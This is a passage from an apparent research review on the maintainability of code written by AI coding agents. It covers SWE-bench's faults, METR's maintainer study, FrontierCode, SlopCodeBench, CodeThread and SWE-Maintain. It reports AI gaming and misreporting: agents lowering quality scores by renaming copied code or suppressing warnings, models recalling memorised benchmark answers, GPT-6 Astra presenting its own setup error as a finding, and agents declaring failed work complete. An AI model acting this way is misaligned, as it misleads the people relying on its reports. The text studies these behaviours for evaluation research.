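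The number of warnings didn't predict the size of the saving. In one pair, the messier version had 2,825 warnings and the cleaner one 94, yet the agent produced 1% more output tokens on the cleaner version.

*The Economic Benefit of Refactoring* (2026), by a Thoughtworks technologist, reports a much larger effect in an extreme case, an application that agents had written almost entirely without human review. All the code for reading and writing its database was in one file of 17,155 lines. The technologist had an agent refactor this file in 15 steps. After each step, the technologist asked a fresh agent to add the same small feature, recorded the cost and discarded the change.

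Input tokens for that feature fell by 83%, from about 160,000 to 27,000, though total code fell by only 3%. The first six steps, which mostly removed repetition, didn't reduce token use at all. Token use fell once the agent began moving code into separate files by subject, and most of the drop came from the last step. Splitting the code arbitrarily probably wouldn't have worked as well, because the agent would have had to open many files to find the right code.

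At $3 per million tokens, the saving was about 40 cents per change. The refactoring used at most five million tokens, or $15 worth, so the savings would cover its token cost within 38 similar changes. A busy project might make that many in a few weeks. This is one feature in one program, though, and the token counts are estimates based on the agent's own report of how much it had read. Output tokens and running time didn't fall, although a slow network and an overgrown build cache may have affected the times.

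The human work involved could easily outweigh savings of this size. The technologist had to tell Claude what kind of restructuring to look for and to step in after nearly seven hours because it had skipped the most valuable step. Similarly, *CodeTaste*, by Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, reports that agents can carry out a refactoring that someone has specified but struggle to find the ones human developers chose. Given only a general area to improve, GPT-5.2 matched the human choices 7.9% of the time, or 15.1% with a separate planning stage. Newer models may well do better.

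Gullstrand Heander and colleagues found that agents doing automated reviews took more turns to read unhealthy code but didn't write more comments on it. Long files may account for most of the extra cost of reviewing this code.

In *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation*, Wirdemann, Borg and colleagues (2026) tried to separate quality from length using almost 25,000 solutions to programming contests. The least healthy Java and C++ files contained about 44% to 45% more tokens than the healthiest. Among files with the same number of lines, part of this gap remained in Java and C++, but it disappeared in Python.

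Messy code may also make AI less reliable. Wirdemann and colleagues had a fairly small model write tests for each file, then planted bugs to see how many the tests caught. For Java, the median share caught rose from 35% in the least healthy files to 95% in the healthiest, though the groups overlapped a lot and the overall correlation was weak. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) found that AI tools broke programs less often when they refactored healthier code. Messy code made Claude Code use more tokens but didn't make it fail more often, perhaps because Claude Code could check its work and try again, whereas the small model had one attempt at each file and couldn't run its tests.

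Ordinary mess in code, then, adds little to the measured cost of using an agent, but code that is hard to search can add a large percentage. Even that increase is often small compared with an engineer's wages.

### When agents optimize the score

Campbell writes that SonarSource designed cognitive complexity on the assumption that people would try to improve whatever the company measured. The danger is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less informative once people treat it as a target. A score predicts maintenance work only because bad scores tend to accompany the causes of that work in code that people write normally. An agent that has to lower the score will look for any edit that lowers it, and the easiest edits may not remove those causes.

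For example, suppose a project rejects any function with a cognitive complexity above 10. An agent could split up the bloated invoice function by moving each of its two loops into its own function and having `exportTotal` choose between them. The three functions would score 6, 3 and 1, so all would pass. But the code would have grown from 20 lines to 26, and a developer changing how the program totals invoices would still have to edit two loops. The tidy version does the same job in 9 lines with a score of 5.

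Other measures have similar loopholes. An agent can rename variables in copied code to avoid the duplication check, add harmless lines to lower the number of warnings per thousand lines, or insert a comment that tells the tool to ignore a warning. It could do this without intending to cheat. If a company trained a model to produce code with good scores, training would reinforce whichever edits raised the scores most easily.

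Trivedi and Schmitt had agents clean the three public codebases by working through lists of warnings. In BCEL, warnings fell by 74%, from 2,711 to 694, but cognitive complexity per thousand lines fell by only 5%. In Genie, warnings fell by 88% and complexity by 6%. Some of the changes were real improvements, such as the named helpers in BCEL, but a team that watched only the number of warnings would have greatly overestimated how much its code had improved.

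Code can also improve without its maintainability score changing. When Gullstrand Heander and colleagues had agents apply a full set of review comments to each pull request, the median CodeHealth score didn't change. Some of those changes may still have been worthwhile, since a file-level score like this can't show whether a bug has been fixed.

A team can reduce the problem by giving the agent one measure to improve and judging the result by another. It can also test directly how hard the code is to change, as the Thoughtworks experiment did, by asking a fresh agent to make a typical change and recording the resources it uses. If the agent that wrote the code doesn't know which change is coming, it can't tailor the code to the test. The benchmark SlopCodeBench tests agents in a similar way, by having them repeatedly extend their own earlier code.

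## Passing tests compared with maintainers' judgement

Researchers have recently begun comparing benchmark test results for agent-written code with the judgements of the people who would have to maintain it.

### How SWE-bench grades a fix

Each SWE-bench problem comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests that grade the agent's fix. One set fails on the old code and should pass if the fix works. The other passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which checks that the fix hasn't broken existing behaviour. The agent sees neither set, and it solves the problem only if every test passes.

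Suppose the complaint about garbled accented letters in the invoicing program became a problem of this kind. One test might export an invoice for a customer called Zoë and check that the name in the file is right. It would fail before the fix and pass after it, while tests of invoice totals would pass both times. An agent's fix could pass all of these tests, and so lose no points, even if it copied existing code, added a needless library or broke an untested feature, as the clumsier version of the export button did. The score would also be unaffected if the fix changed hundreds of lines where ten would do, ignored the project's conventions, or came without a test of its own, so that a later edit could bring the fault back unnoticed.

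### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Tests can also reject good code. In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove SWE-bench problems whose tests did this. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500. AI companies then widely reported scores on this set, called SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting these scores and advised other companies to stop too.

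Many of the tests were still faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required one particular implementation. For example, one issue in the code checker pylint is a request for a diagram tool to read type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue did not describe. One issue in SymPy, a mathematics library, describes a single missing root, but its tests also cover two other bugs that the original human fix addressed.

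That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the other problems and none of these would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

Models had also seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter that the issue didn't ask for, and in its reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the Django web framework had added it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three reproduced exact details of some problems or fixes. Newer models' near-perfect scores may therefore be partly due to memory. The score alone doesn't show whether this inflation is larger than the effect of faulty tests, which make agents look worse than they are.

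### What maintainers thought of fixes that passed

METR's March 2026 study tested whether maintainers would accept the fixes that SWE-bench counts as successes. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 agent-written pull requests for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues. The fixes came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

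METR put each fix into a private GitHub copy of the project as it stood at the time of the issue. The maintainers either accepted the fix or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR didn't tell them whether a human or an AI had written it. The maintainers had no automated test runs or style checks, but METR told them that the fixes had passed the benchmark's tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests in the pull requests, which favoured the agents.

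Fixes that failed the benchmark's tests counted as rejected. METR checked this assumption on 31 such fixes, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests. OpenAI's much higher error rate comes from problems it picked because a model kept failing them, so both results can be right.

Reviewers are also inconsistent. To measure this, METR included 47 of the human-written fixes that the projects had originally merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Many of the rejections were probably close calls rather than signs of bad code, since the maintainers rated the human fixes, on average, as 90% of the way to being mergeable.

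METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%. Suppose an agent attempts 100 issues, passes the tests on 60, and has 24 of its fixes accepted. Its adjusted acceptance rate is 24% / 0.68, or about 35%, which narrows the gap between its test pass rate and its acceptance rate from 36 percentage points to 25. The adjustment assumes that reviewers reject sound agent code about as often as they rejected the human fixes.

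Across the five models, the adjusted gap averaged 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged. The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline, which is based on only 47 human fixes. The true acceptance rate for human fixes could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap in the example between 16 and 30 points.

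Maintainers rejected some fixes for poor code quality, such as wordy code or disregard for the project's standards. They rejected others because the fix broke other code, or didn't properly solve the reported problem despite passing the tests. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing fixes broke other code or didn't properly solve the problem. Fewer of Claude Opus 4's fixes failed the tests, and more had poor quality as their only fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, and GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models in that respect.

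METR also expressed the gap in terms of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgement. These figures are rough because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length.

It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only the best models available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. In scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

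Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally read the review and revise. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of satisfying a maintainer, and it thinks better prompting and a chance to respond could resolve many of the quality problems. If an agent can correct its fix in a few minutes, a rejection does little harm and the project still gets the fix. The models are also old by now, as the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025.

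### A merge decision as a forecast

A maintainer deciding whether to merge a change makes a rough version of the cost model's calculation, weighing the benefit to users against the expected upkeep. They also know things about the project that no code score includes. For example, if they plan to add a tax-number column next month, they will object to a second copy of the formatting code. Their decision is therefore better evidence of net value than a passing test.

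But the maintainers' judgement is a forecast of maintenance effort, and METR's baseline suggests that it is a noisy one. The maintainers never merged the fixes, so nobody could check later whether the accepted ones were easier to maintain than the rejected ones. Benchmarks that make agents build on earlier agent code can measure some of that effort directly. A yes-or-no decision also gives no hours to put into the formula, since maintainers can reject both a fix with awkward naming and a fix that corrupts data.

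Maintainers may also wrongly assume that people will do most of the later work on the code. They object partly to code that they would find hard to read. If agents do most of that work and messy code raises agents' costs by only a few percent, as Trivedi and Schmitt measured, some of those objections concern small costs. METR expects that review standards may shift as agents write and review more code. Maintainers can also underestimate the later work, because a reviewer reading quickly can accept a change with a hidden fault that takes days to trace.

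### FrontierCode

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company behind the coding agent Devin, is meant to reduce the noise by having maintainers write down their standards in advance. The first version, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The maintainers who wrote them spent more than 40 hours on each task. The agent gets a short request and the project's general rules on testing and style, and has to infer everything else from the code.

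Each task has a list of criteria, including blockers, which a solution must meet for the maintainer to agree to merge it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, even if it meets every other criterion. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets, including minor ones such as readability. For example, a solution that meets every blocker but misses minor criteria worth a fifth of the total weight scores 80%.

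The checks cover much of what SWE-bench leaves out:

- Hidden tests check the behaviour. If a valid solution uses different names from the ones in the tests, an AI model can first adapt the tests to fit, which should rescue correct fixes like those that failed on `get_annotation`.
- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they have to fail. A test that passes on the broken code hasn't captured the problem.
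- Limits on files and lines catch changes that spread further than they need to.
- An AI model reads the change and grades it against the maintainer's written instructions on matters such as design and conventions.

In one task, every warning in a C++ project had to go through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest straight to the error stream. Users see the same text, but if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker. No test of current behaviour would have caught the problem, and it does no harm unless somebody changes the function, so the blocker depends on the maintainer's view of what might happen later.

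To check the criteria, task authors tried to pass with deliberately bad solutions, and also wrote valid but unusual solutions to see whether the grader would reject them. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, uses the same method but harder tasks. The reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more blockers. More of the criteria concern thoroughness, such as fixing a bug in a second place that the request didn't mention.

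| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

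In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. The top two models in the table each scored about 10 points lower on the harder version of the benchmark than on the older one, and the other six scored between 19 and 27 points lower. A firm that chose a cheaper model because it was only a few points behind on the older version could have considerably more review and repair work than it expected.

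The share of the model's changes that maintainers would merge is higher than its score of 49.1%, because solutions that clear every blocker still lose points for minor faults. If passing solutions earned 85% of the points on average, about 58% of all solutions would have passed.

A score of 100% is not the human level either. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human fixes they saw, and FrontierCode is probably stricter than ordinary review. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the pull request the project merged. Cognition says its audits often found subtle edge cases in the projects' own solutions, including one security vulnerability.

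The company also competes on its own benchmark. In *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), Cognition advertised its new coding model with its score of 50.0% on version 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1. On version 2.0, SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth among the eight models in the table, so the new version at least doesn't seem to favour it. Kimi K3, the model from which the company trained SWE-2, fell by almost the same number of points, which is some evidence that the training improved SWE-2 generally rather than just fitting it to the older tasks.

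Outsiders can't easily check the tasks because the company keeps them private to stop models from learning the answers. Epoch AI, a research group that reviews benchmarks, rates the benchmark "Not enough info" in its assessment, *FrontierCode 1.1*.

### Epoch's test on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks based on its staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the criteria that a human employee's work would have to meet, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely automate the task.

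In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if a person had submitted it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a new round with those two models and four others, none of which met the employee standard.

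Meeting 65% of the criteria doesn't save 65% of the work, because the models may have met the easier criteria and someone still has to find and fix each mistake. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer could discover this only by checking how the experiment was run, which takes much longer than reading the write-up. If a task takes a person 10 hours, and checking and repairing the AI's attempt takes 7, the AI saves 3 hours, or none if the person has to start again.

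The result probably understates what agents can do in software, because Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. Epoch also drops tasks from the test once models can do them. It removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The average therefore covers only work that still needs a person, and it could stay well below 100% even as Epoch hands more of its tasks to models.

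## Benchmarks in which agents build on earlier agent code

Researchers can measure some of the later work directly by giving an agent a second task that builds on the code from the first.

SWE-bench can't measure whether an agent's code makes later changes harder, because it discards that code after grading and starts every task from code that people wrote. Suppose a benchmark kept the code instead, and an agent added an export button by copying the program's date-formatting function rather than reusing it. If the next task were to change how the program writes dates, an agent starting from that code could miss the copy, and a test could catch the mistake.

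*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) linked 304 issues from 54 Python projects into chains and found that agents' performance fell by up to 70% as the chains grew longer. The later bugs may have been harder to begin with, or the agents' earlier fixes may have made them harder. Running a sequence of tasks isn't enough to tell which. Researchers have to run the same later task on two versions of the code, one by an agent and one by a person.

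### SlopCodeBench: programs that grow in stages

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 problems, each split into three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. The agent starts with an empty folder and writes a program for the first stage. At each later stage it gets new requirements and its own earlier code, but no record of the session in which it wrote that code. The requirements describe only what the program should do, so the agent decides how to organize it. The agent never sees the tests.

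In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first stage covers only Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version will have to rewrite much of it at the second stage and again at the fifth.

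Orlanski and colleagues track two scores. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. Each function f gets a "mass" based on its cyclomatic complexity, CC, and its number of lines of code, SLOC:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions)

Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and ten functions of 16 lines with a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 16 × √100 = 160 and each small one has 4 × √16 = 16, so erosion is 160 / 320, or 50%. If the agent adds the next feature by putting 44 lines and eight branches into the large function, the function's mass rises to 24 × √144 = 288 and erosion to 64%. If it writes three more small functions instead, erosion falls to 43%.

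The other score is verbosity:

Verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other lines) / (all lines)

The researchers wrote 137 rules for wasteful patterns, such as a variable used only once. Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that break a rule or are duplicates. A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once, so a 1,000-line program with 200 wasteful lines and 150 duplicated ones, 50 of which are both, has a verbosity of 30%.

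Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions per program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. On one problem, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard library to read the user's options, but by the end the agent had replaced it with a hand-written loop that repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

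Orlanski and colleagues also scored 473 open-source Python projects. The average agent program had about twice the erosion and verbosity of these projects, and only 18 of them were more verbose. Erosion also rose faster in agent code, by 2.6 percentage points per stage, compared with 0.5 points from one sampled human commit to the next. These rates are hard to compare because a stage adds a major feature to a small new program, while a commit may change a few lines of a large, old one. Agent and human code differed less in how often they got worse. Verbosity rose in 68% of the human projects with enough history to check, and erosion rose in 53%.

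Asking for clean code had a large effect on the scores. Orlanski and colleagues tried one prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, such as heavy nesting and needless checks, and another that told the agent to plan first and tidy up at the end. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5, the model that passed the most stages.

| Code | Erosion | Verbosity | Stages passing every test | Cost per stage |
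|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human projects, average | 0.34 | 0.19 | – | – |
| All agents, average | 0.68 | 0.44 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5, plain prompt | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5, list of bad habits | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |
| GPT-5.5, plan first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | $1.61 |

With either prompt, GPT-5.5's code had less erosion than the average human project, and with the prompt that listed bad habits it was about as verbose. So the twofold gap between agents and people partly reflects how the agents were prompted. But the prompts mostly made the code start out cleaner, and it still got worse at about the same rate. GPT-5.5 also passed fewer stages, but the drop from 14.8% to 9.2% is only 11 stages out of 196, and GPT-5.4 lost just three, so it is uncertain how much asking for cleaner code lowers the pass rate.

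Whether erosion makes the next stage harder is much less clear. Its correlation was −0.02 with the next stage's pass rate and 0.17 with the next stage's cost. The number of lines correlated more strongly with both, at −0.21 and 0.50. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the first and the last, but a bigger program costs more to read even if it is well organized. SlopCodeBench has no human-written versions of these programs, so it can't show how much of the increase is due to how the agents wrote the code.

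Failures from earlier stages had a more visible effect. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests in 28.1% of stages, but in only 14.8% did it also pass all the tests from earlier stages. About half of the stages that passed the new tests therefore failed at least one earlier test.

### CodeThread: the same task on human and agent code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, supplied the comparison that SlopCodeBench lacks. Their method, CodeThread, turns an ordinary benchmark problem into two tasks:

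1. The researchers take the project as it stood before the human fix and delete the contents of the functions that the problem concerns.
2. An agent rewrites those functions from a written description. The original human code serves as the other version.
3. The researchers keep the case only if the agent's version passes all the existing tests but does not yet solve the original problem.
4. The same agent attempts the original problem twice, once on each version.

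The experiment used four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, on problems from four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agent solved fewer problems when it started from agent code. It solved more in three combinations, and one showed no difference. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for the open-weight model GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Across all runs, the share of problems solved fell from 53% to 48%. The drop was larger for refactoring, at about 8 points, than for bug fixes, at about 4.

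Patel and colleagues then looked at 405 cases in which the agent succeeded on one starting version and failed on the other. They compared the two versions on cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity and two measures of length. None of these differences helped predict which version the agent would fail on.

The most informative feature of the starting code was a change in how it checked inputs or handled errors. For example, the human function might raise an error when a value is missing, while the agent's function silently substitutes a default. No existing test covers the difference, so both versions pass, but later work may depend on it. When the agent's version had a change like this, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high as when it didn't.

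This explains only a small part of the drop. An AI judge traced the failed test to such a change in about 21% of the 262 cases it examined, and for most of the others the cause is unknown. Larger edits in the second task were also associated with failure on agent code, but they may be a symptom of the problem rather than its cause.

Two features of the method may exaggerate the drop. The human code and its real fix are public, so models may have seen both in training, and a remembered fix will fit the human version better. The third step also removes every case in which the agent's rewrite solved the original problem. Patel and colleagues needed this filter because a solved problem leaves no second task, and they describe many of these solutions as incidental. But in some of those cases the agent may have avoided a bug that the human wrote, which would have saved repair work later.

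### SWE-Maintain: the same task after two different histories

CodeThread includes only agent code that passes the existing tests. In a real project, some of the agent's earlier changes will be wrong, and the next task will still build on them. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, SWE-Maintain, to measure how much this harms later work.

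The benchmark has 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode consists of three real changes from a project's history, in their original order, such as a bug fix followed by two features. To check each episode, the researchers applied the developers' own three patches and kept the episode only if, after each patch, the tests for that change and all earlier changes passed. They excluded a few tests that a later change deliberately made obsolete. Since the developers' patches could pass all the remaining tests, the agent's code is at fault if one of them fails later.

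The agent then works through the episode:

1. It attempts the first change on the project's original code.
2. It attempts the second change twice. One attempt starts from the developers' version of the first change, and the other from the agent's own.
3. It attempts the third change twice, once after the developers' first two patches and once after its own first two.

Each attempt is a fresh session, so only the code carries over. Both attempts use the same request, model and hidden tests, so the difference between their success rates reflects the effect of the inherited code and some random variation, not the difficulty of the task.

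Pan and colleagues ran five coding systems, including Claude Code, with two models each. Nine of the ten combinations completed 100 episodes and one completed 98, and each episode had two later changes, giving 1,996 pairs. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own earlier code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). The success rate fell for all ten combinations. For comparison, the researchers also ran the first change twice from identical code, and the two sets of runs differed by 1.8 points in the opposite direction.

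The loss grows to 14.0 percentage points if success also requires all the tests from earlier changes to pass. Agents met this standard in 33.6% of attempts when they started from the developers' code and 19.6% when they started from their own.

#### A worked example

One episode comes from python_unidiff, a library that reads patches, which are text files listing the lines a code change adds and removes. The first task was to add a function that accepts a patch as a string. The library could already read a patch from an open file, one line at a time.

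The developers wrapped the string in `StringIO`, a standard Python tool that makes a string behave like an open file. The agent, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, called `splitlines()` instead. The two look equivalent, but they treat the invisible character at the end of each line differently:

| Method | What the library receives from a two-line string |
|---|---|
| `StringIO(data)` | `"first\n"`, then `"second\n"` |
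| `data.splitlines()` | `"first"`, then `"second"` |

The library needs the line endings, so the agent's version failed the hidden tests. The agent couldn't see those tests and finished without noticing.

The second task was to let the library's main class accept strings too. The agent used `StringIO` and passed when it started from the developers' code. When it started from its own code, it copied the `splitlines()` approach from the function it had written into the class, and failed for the same reason as before.

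In technical debt terms, the principal after the first task was the work of correcting about one line. The interest was a failed second task, and the principal then grew because the fault was in two places. The code was short and easy to read, and a complexity score would not have revealed the fault.

#### Where the loss comes from

Pan and colleagues call this kind of debt an inherited test failure. To see how much of the loss it accounts for, they split the pairs by whether the agent's own starting code passed all the tests from earlier changes.

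| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | New task solved and all earlier tests passing, from developers' code | Same, from agent's code | Difference in points | Difference for the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |

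About two-thirds of the agents' starting points already failed earlier tests. Pairs with these starting points account for more than nine-tenths of the 5.6-point loss on new tasks. When the inherited code passed the earlier tests, the agent did about as well on its own code as on the developers'. The difference is +2.7 points, with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1, after excluding 28 pairs in which the next task was already solved or the researchers couldn't check whether it was.

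The 1.9% figure probably understates how well agents can repair earlier failures. Nobody asked them to fix those failures, and they couldn't see the tests that would have revealed them. In most projects, the tests for a change enter the repository with it, and the next agent would run them. The 14.0-point loss is therefore closer to the loss from undetected failures. The 5.6-point loss is less affected by this problem because it measures only whether the new task succeeded.

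"Inherited failure" also covers more than broken features. In 28% of these cases, the requested behaviour was missing because the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, which a maintainer would notice. In another 26%, the failures involved missing or mismatched names, which can happen when the agent's code works but uses names the developers' tests don't expect. The more worrying cases are those where the inherited code ran but gave wrong results, as in python_unidiff. In these cases, agents still solved the new task 4.4 points less often.

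### Messy code or broken behaviour

Convoluted code does not seem to be the main reason agent code makes later work harder. In SWE-Maintain, agents mostly didn't struggle with earlier agent code that worked. Pan and colleagues also checked whether the complexity or size of an agent's earlier change predicted failure on the next task, and found no clear association, although they had only 36 such failures to study. In SlopCodeBench, erosion barely predicted whether the next stage would pass. In Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, Claude Code did not fail more often on the messier programs.

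CodeThread's agents lost about 5 points on code that passed every existing test, but this conflicts with Pan and colleagues' result less than it seems to. Their estimate of +2.7 points covers the new task and the earlier tests together. For the new task alone, which is nearer to what CodeThread measures, the difference was −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6. A loss of 3 points would fit that interval, and CodeThread's 5 points may be somewhat too high because of training data and the filter. The feature that best predicted failure in CodeThread was also a change in behaviour, though no test had covered it.

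A second SWE-Maintain case shows how code can pass its tests and still cause failures later. In parse_crontab, a library that reads schedules, the first task was to make the code work under Python 3, which had removed some names that the old code used. The developers redefined those names once for the whole file, while the agent edited only the places that were failing. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. When later code from the project's history used the old names again, 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version.

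This was partly bad luck, because the later code came from people who knew that the names were available. If the project had adopted the agent's version, they would have written something else. Any benchmark that replays a project's human-written history will penalize agent code for being different as well as for being wrong. But the agent had also fixed only the symptoms, not the general problem, and a reviewer could reasonably object to that.

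The evidence suggests that earlier agent code hinders later agents mainly through broken behaviour, at least for small changes. The evidence on the architecture of whole programs is weaker. Agents had little chance to choose a bad architecture in CodeThread, where the researchers chose the functions and described what each should do, or in SWE-Maintain, where the typical developer patch changed 17 lines. SlopCodeBench gave agents that chance, but it has no human version for comparison. A poor overall design could still make later work harder in ways that none of the three benchmarks would detect.

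Messy code may also cause some of the broken behaviour. An agent editing a 240-line function is probably more likely to damage something than one editing a 20-line function, and the damage would appear in the results as a test failure. Preventing the failures would help whether or not messy code causes them. A team can keep the tests from every earlier task and run them after each change, which takes little more than machine time.

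These losses can go into the cost model as a rough estimate of extra upkeep. If a failed attempt takes two hours of a developer's time, a 5.6-point loss adds about 7 minutes to the average later task, and a 14.0-point loss adds about 17 minutes. Computing adds little to the cost, because when agents succeeded from both starting points, they used only about 3% more tokens on their own code.

### How far the results carry

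The subgroup whose inherited code passes is skewed toward easier projects and the agents' better work, because agents had to do well on the earlier tasks to be in it. Comparing the two histories on the same tasks corrects for the easier projects but not for the better work. The result shows that good agent code is a sound starting point. It doesn't show that the other two-thirds would have been equally sound if someone had fixed the test failures, because that code may have had other faults too. Researchers could test this directly by repairing only the failures and running the next task again.

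SWE-Maintain also covers only three changes in a row. The loss on new tasks grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third, and nobody knows where it levels off. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed seven projects through 9 to 23 larger pieces of work each. Agents scored above 80% when every piece started from the project's real code, but at most 38% when they continued from their own. They kept adding new features at a steady rate, but regressions accumulated faster than they could fix them. The score combines new features and regressions, so these figures aren't comparable with SWE-Maintain's, but they suggest that undetected failures do more harm as a sequence goes on.

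The projects in SWE-Maintain are small, with a median of 1,744 lines of Python. In a large codebase, more code depends on each function, so a failure could affect more later tasks. But large projects often have better tests, which would catch more failures before the next task begins.

Both models tested, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, are weaker than the best now available. Even with the better coding systems, they solved only about half of the first tasks. A model that solves 90% of them would leave far fewer failures for the next task, so most of the measured loss should shrink accordingly.

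On bigger jobs, however, even recent models often fail. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine models 69 projects of 5 to 15 steps, with two to four hours for each step. In one project, the model writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then updates it for four newer versions of the language. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of the steps, but it passed every step of a project in only 18.5% of its runs.

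Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that came after a success and 14.1% of those that came after a failure. Errors inherited from earlier code would produce this pattern, but so would differences in project difficulty or model ability. Zeng and colleagues plan to also run each step starting from correct code, which would help separate these explanations.

Records of the failed steps suggest that many of the failures are avoidable. Only 12% of failed steps came close to the time limit. In 52%, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found that its program gave an invalid number where the documentation called for zero, but accepted the result because the inherited code did the same. In runs that passed, agents tended to check their work against something independent, such as an official test suite or the original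 program, whereas failing agents often relied on their own tests.

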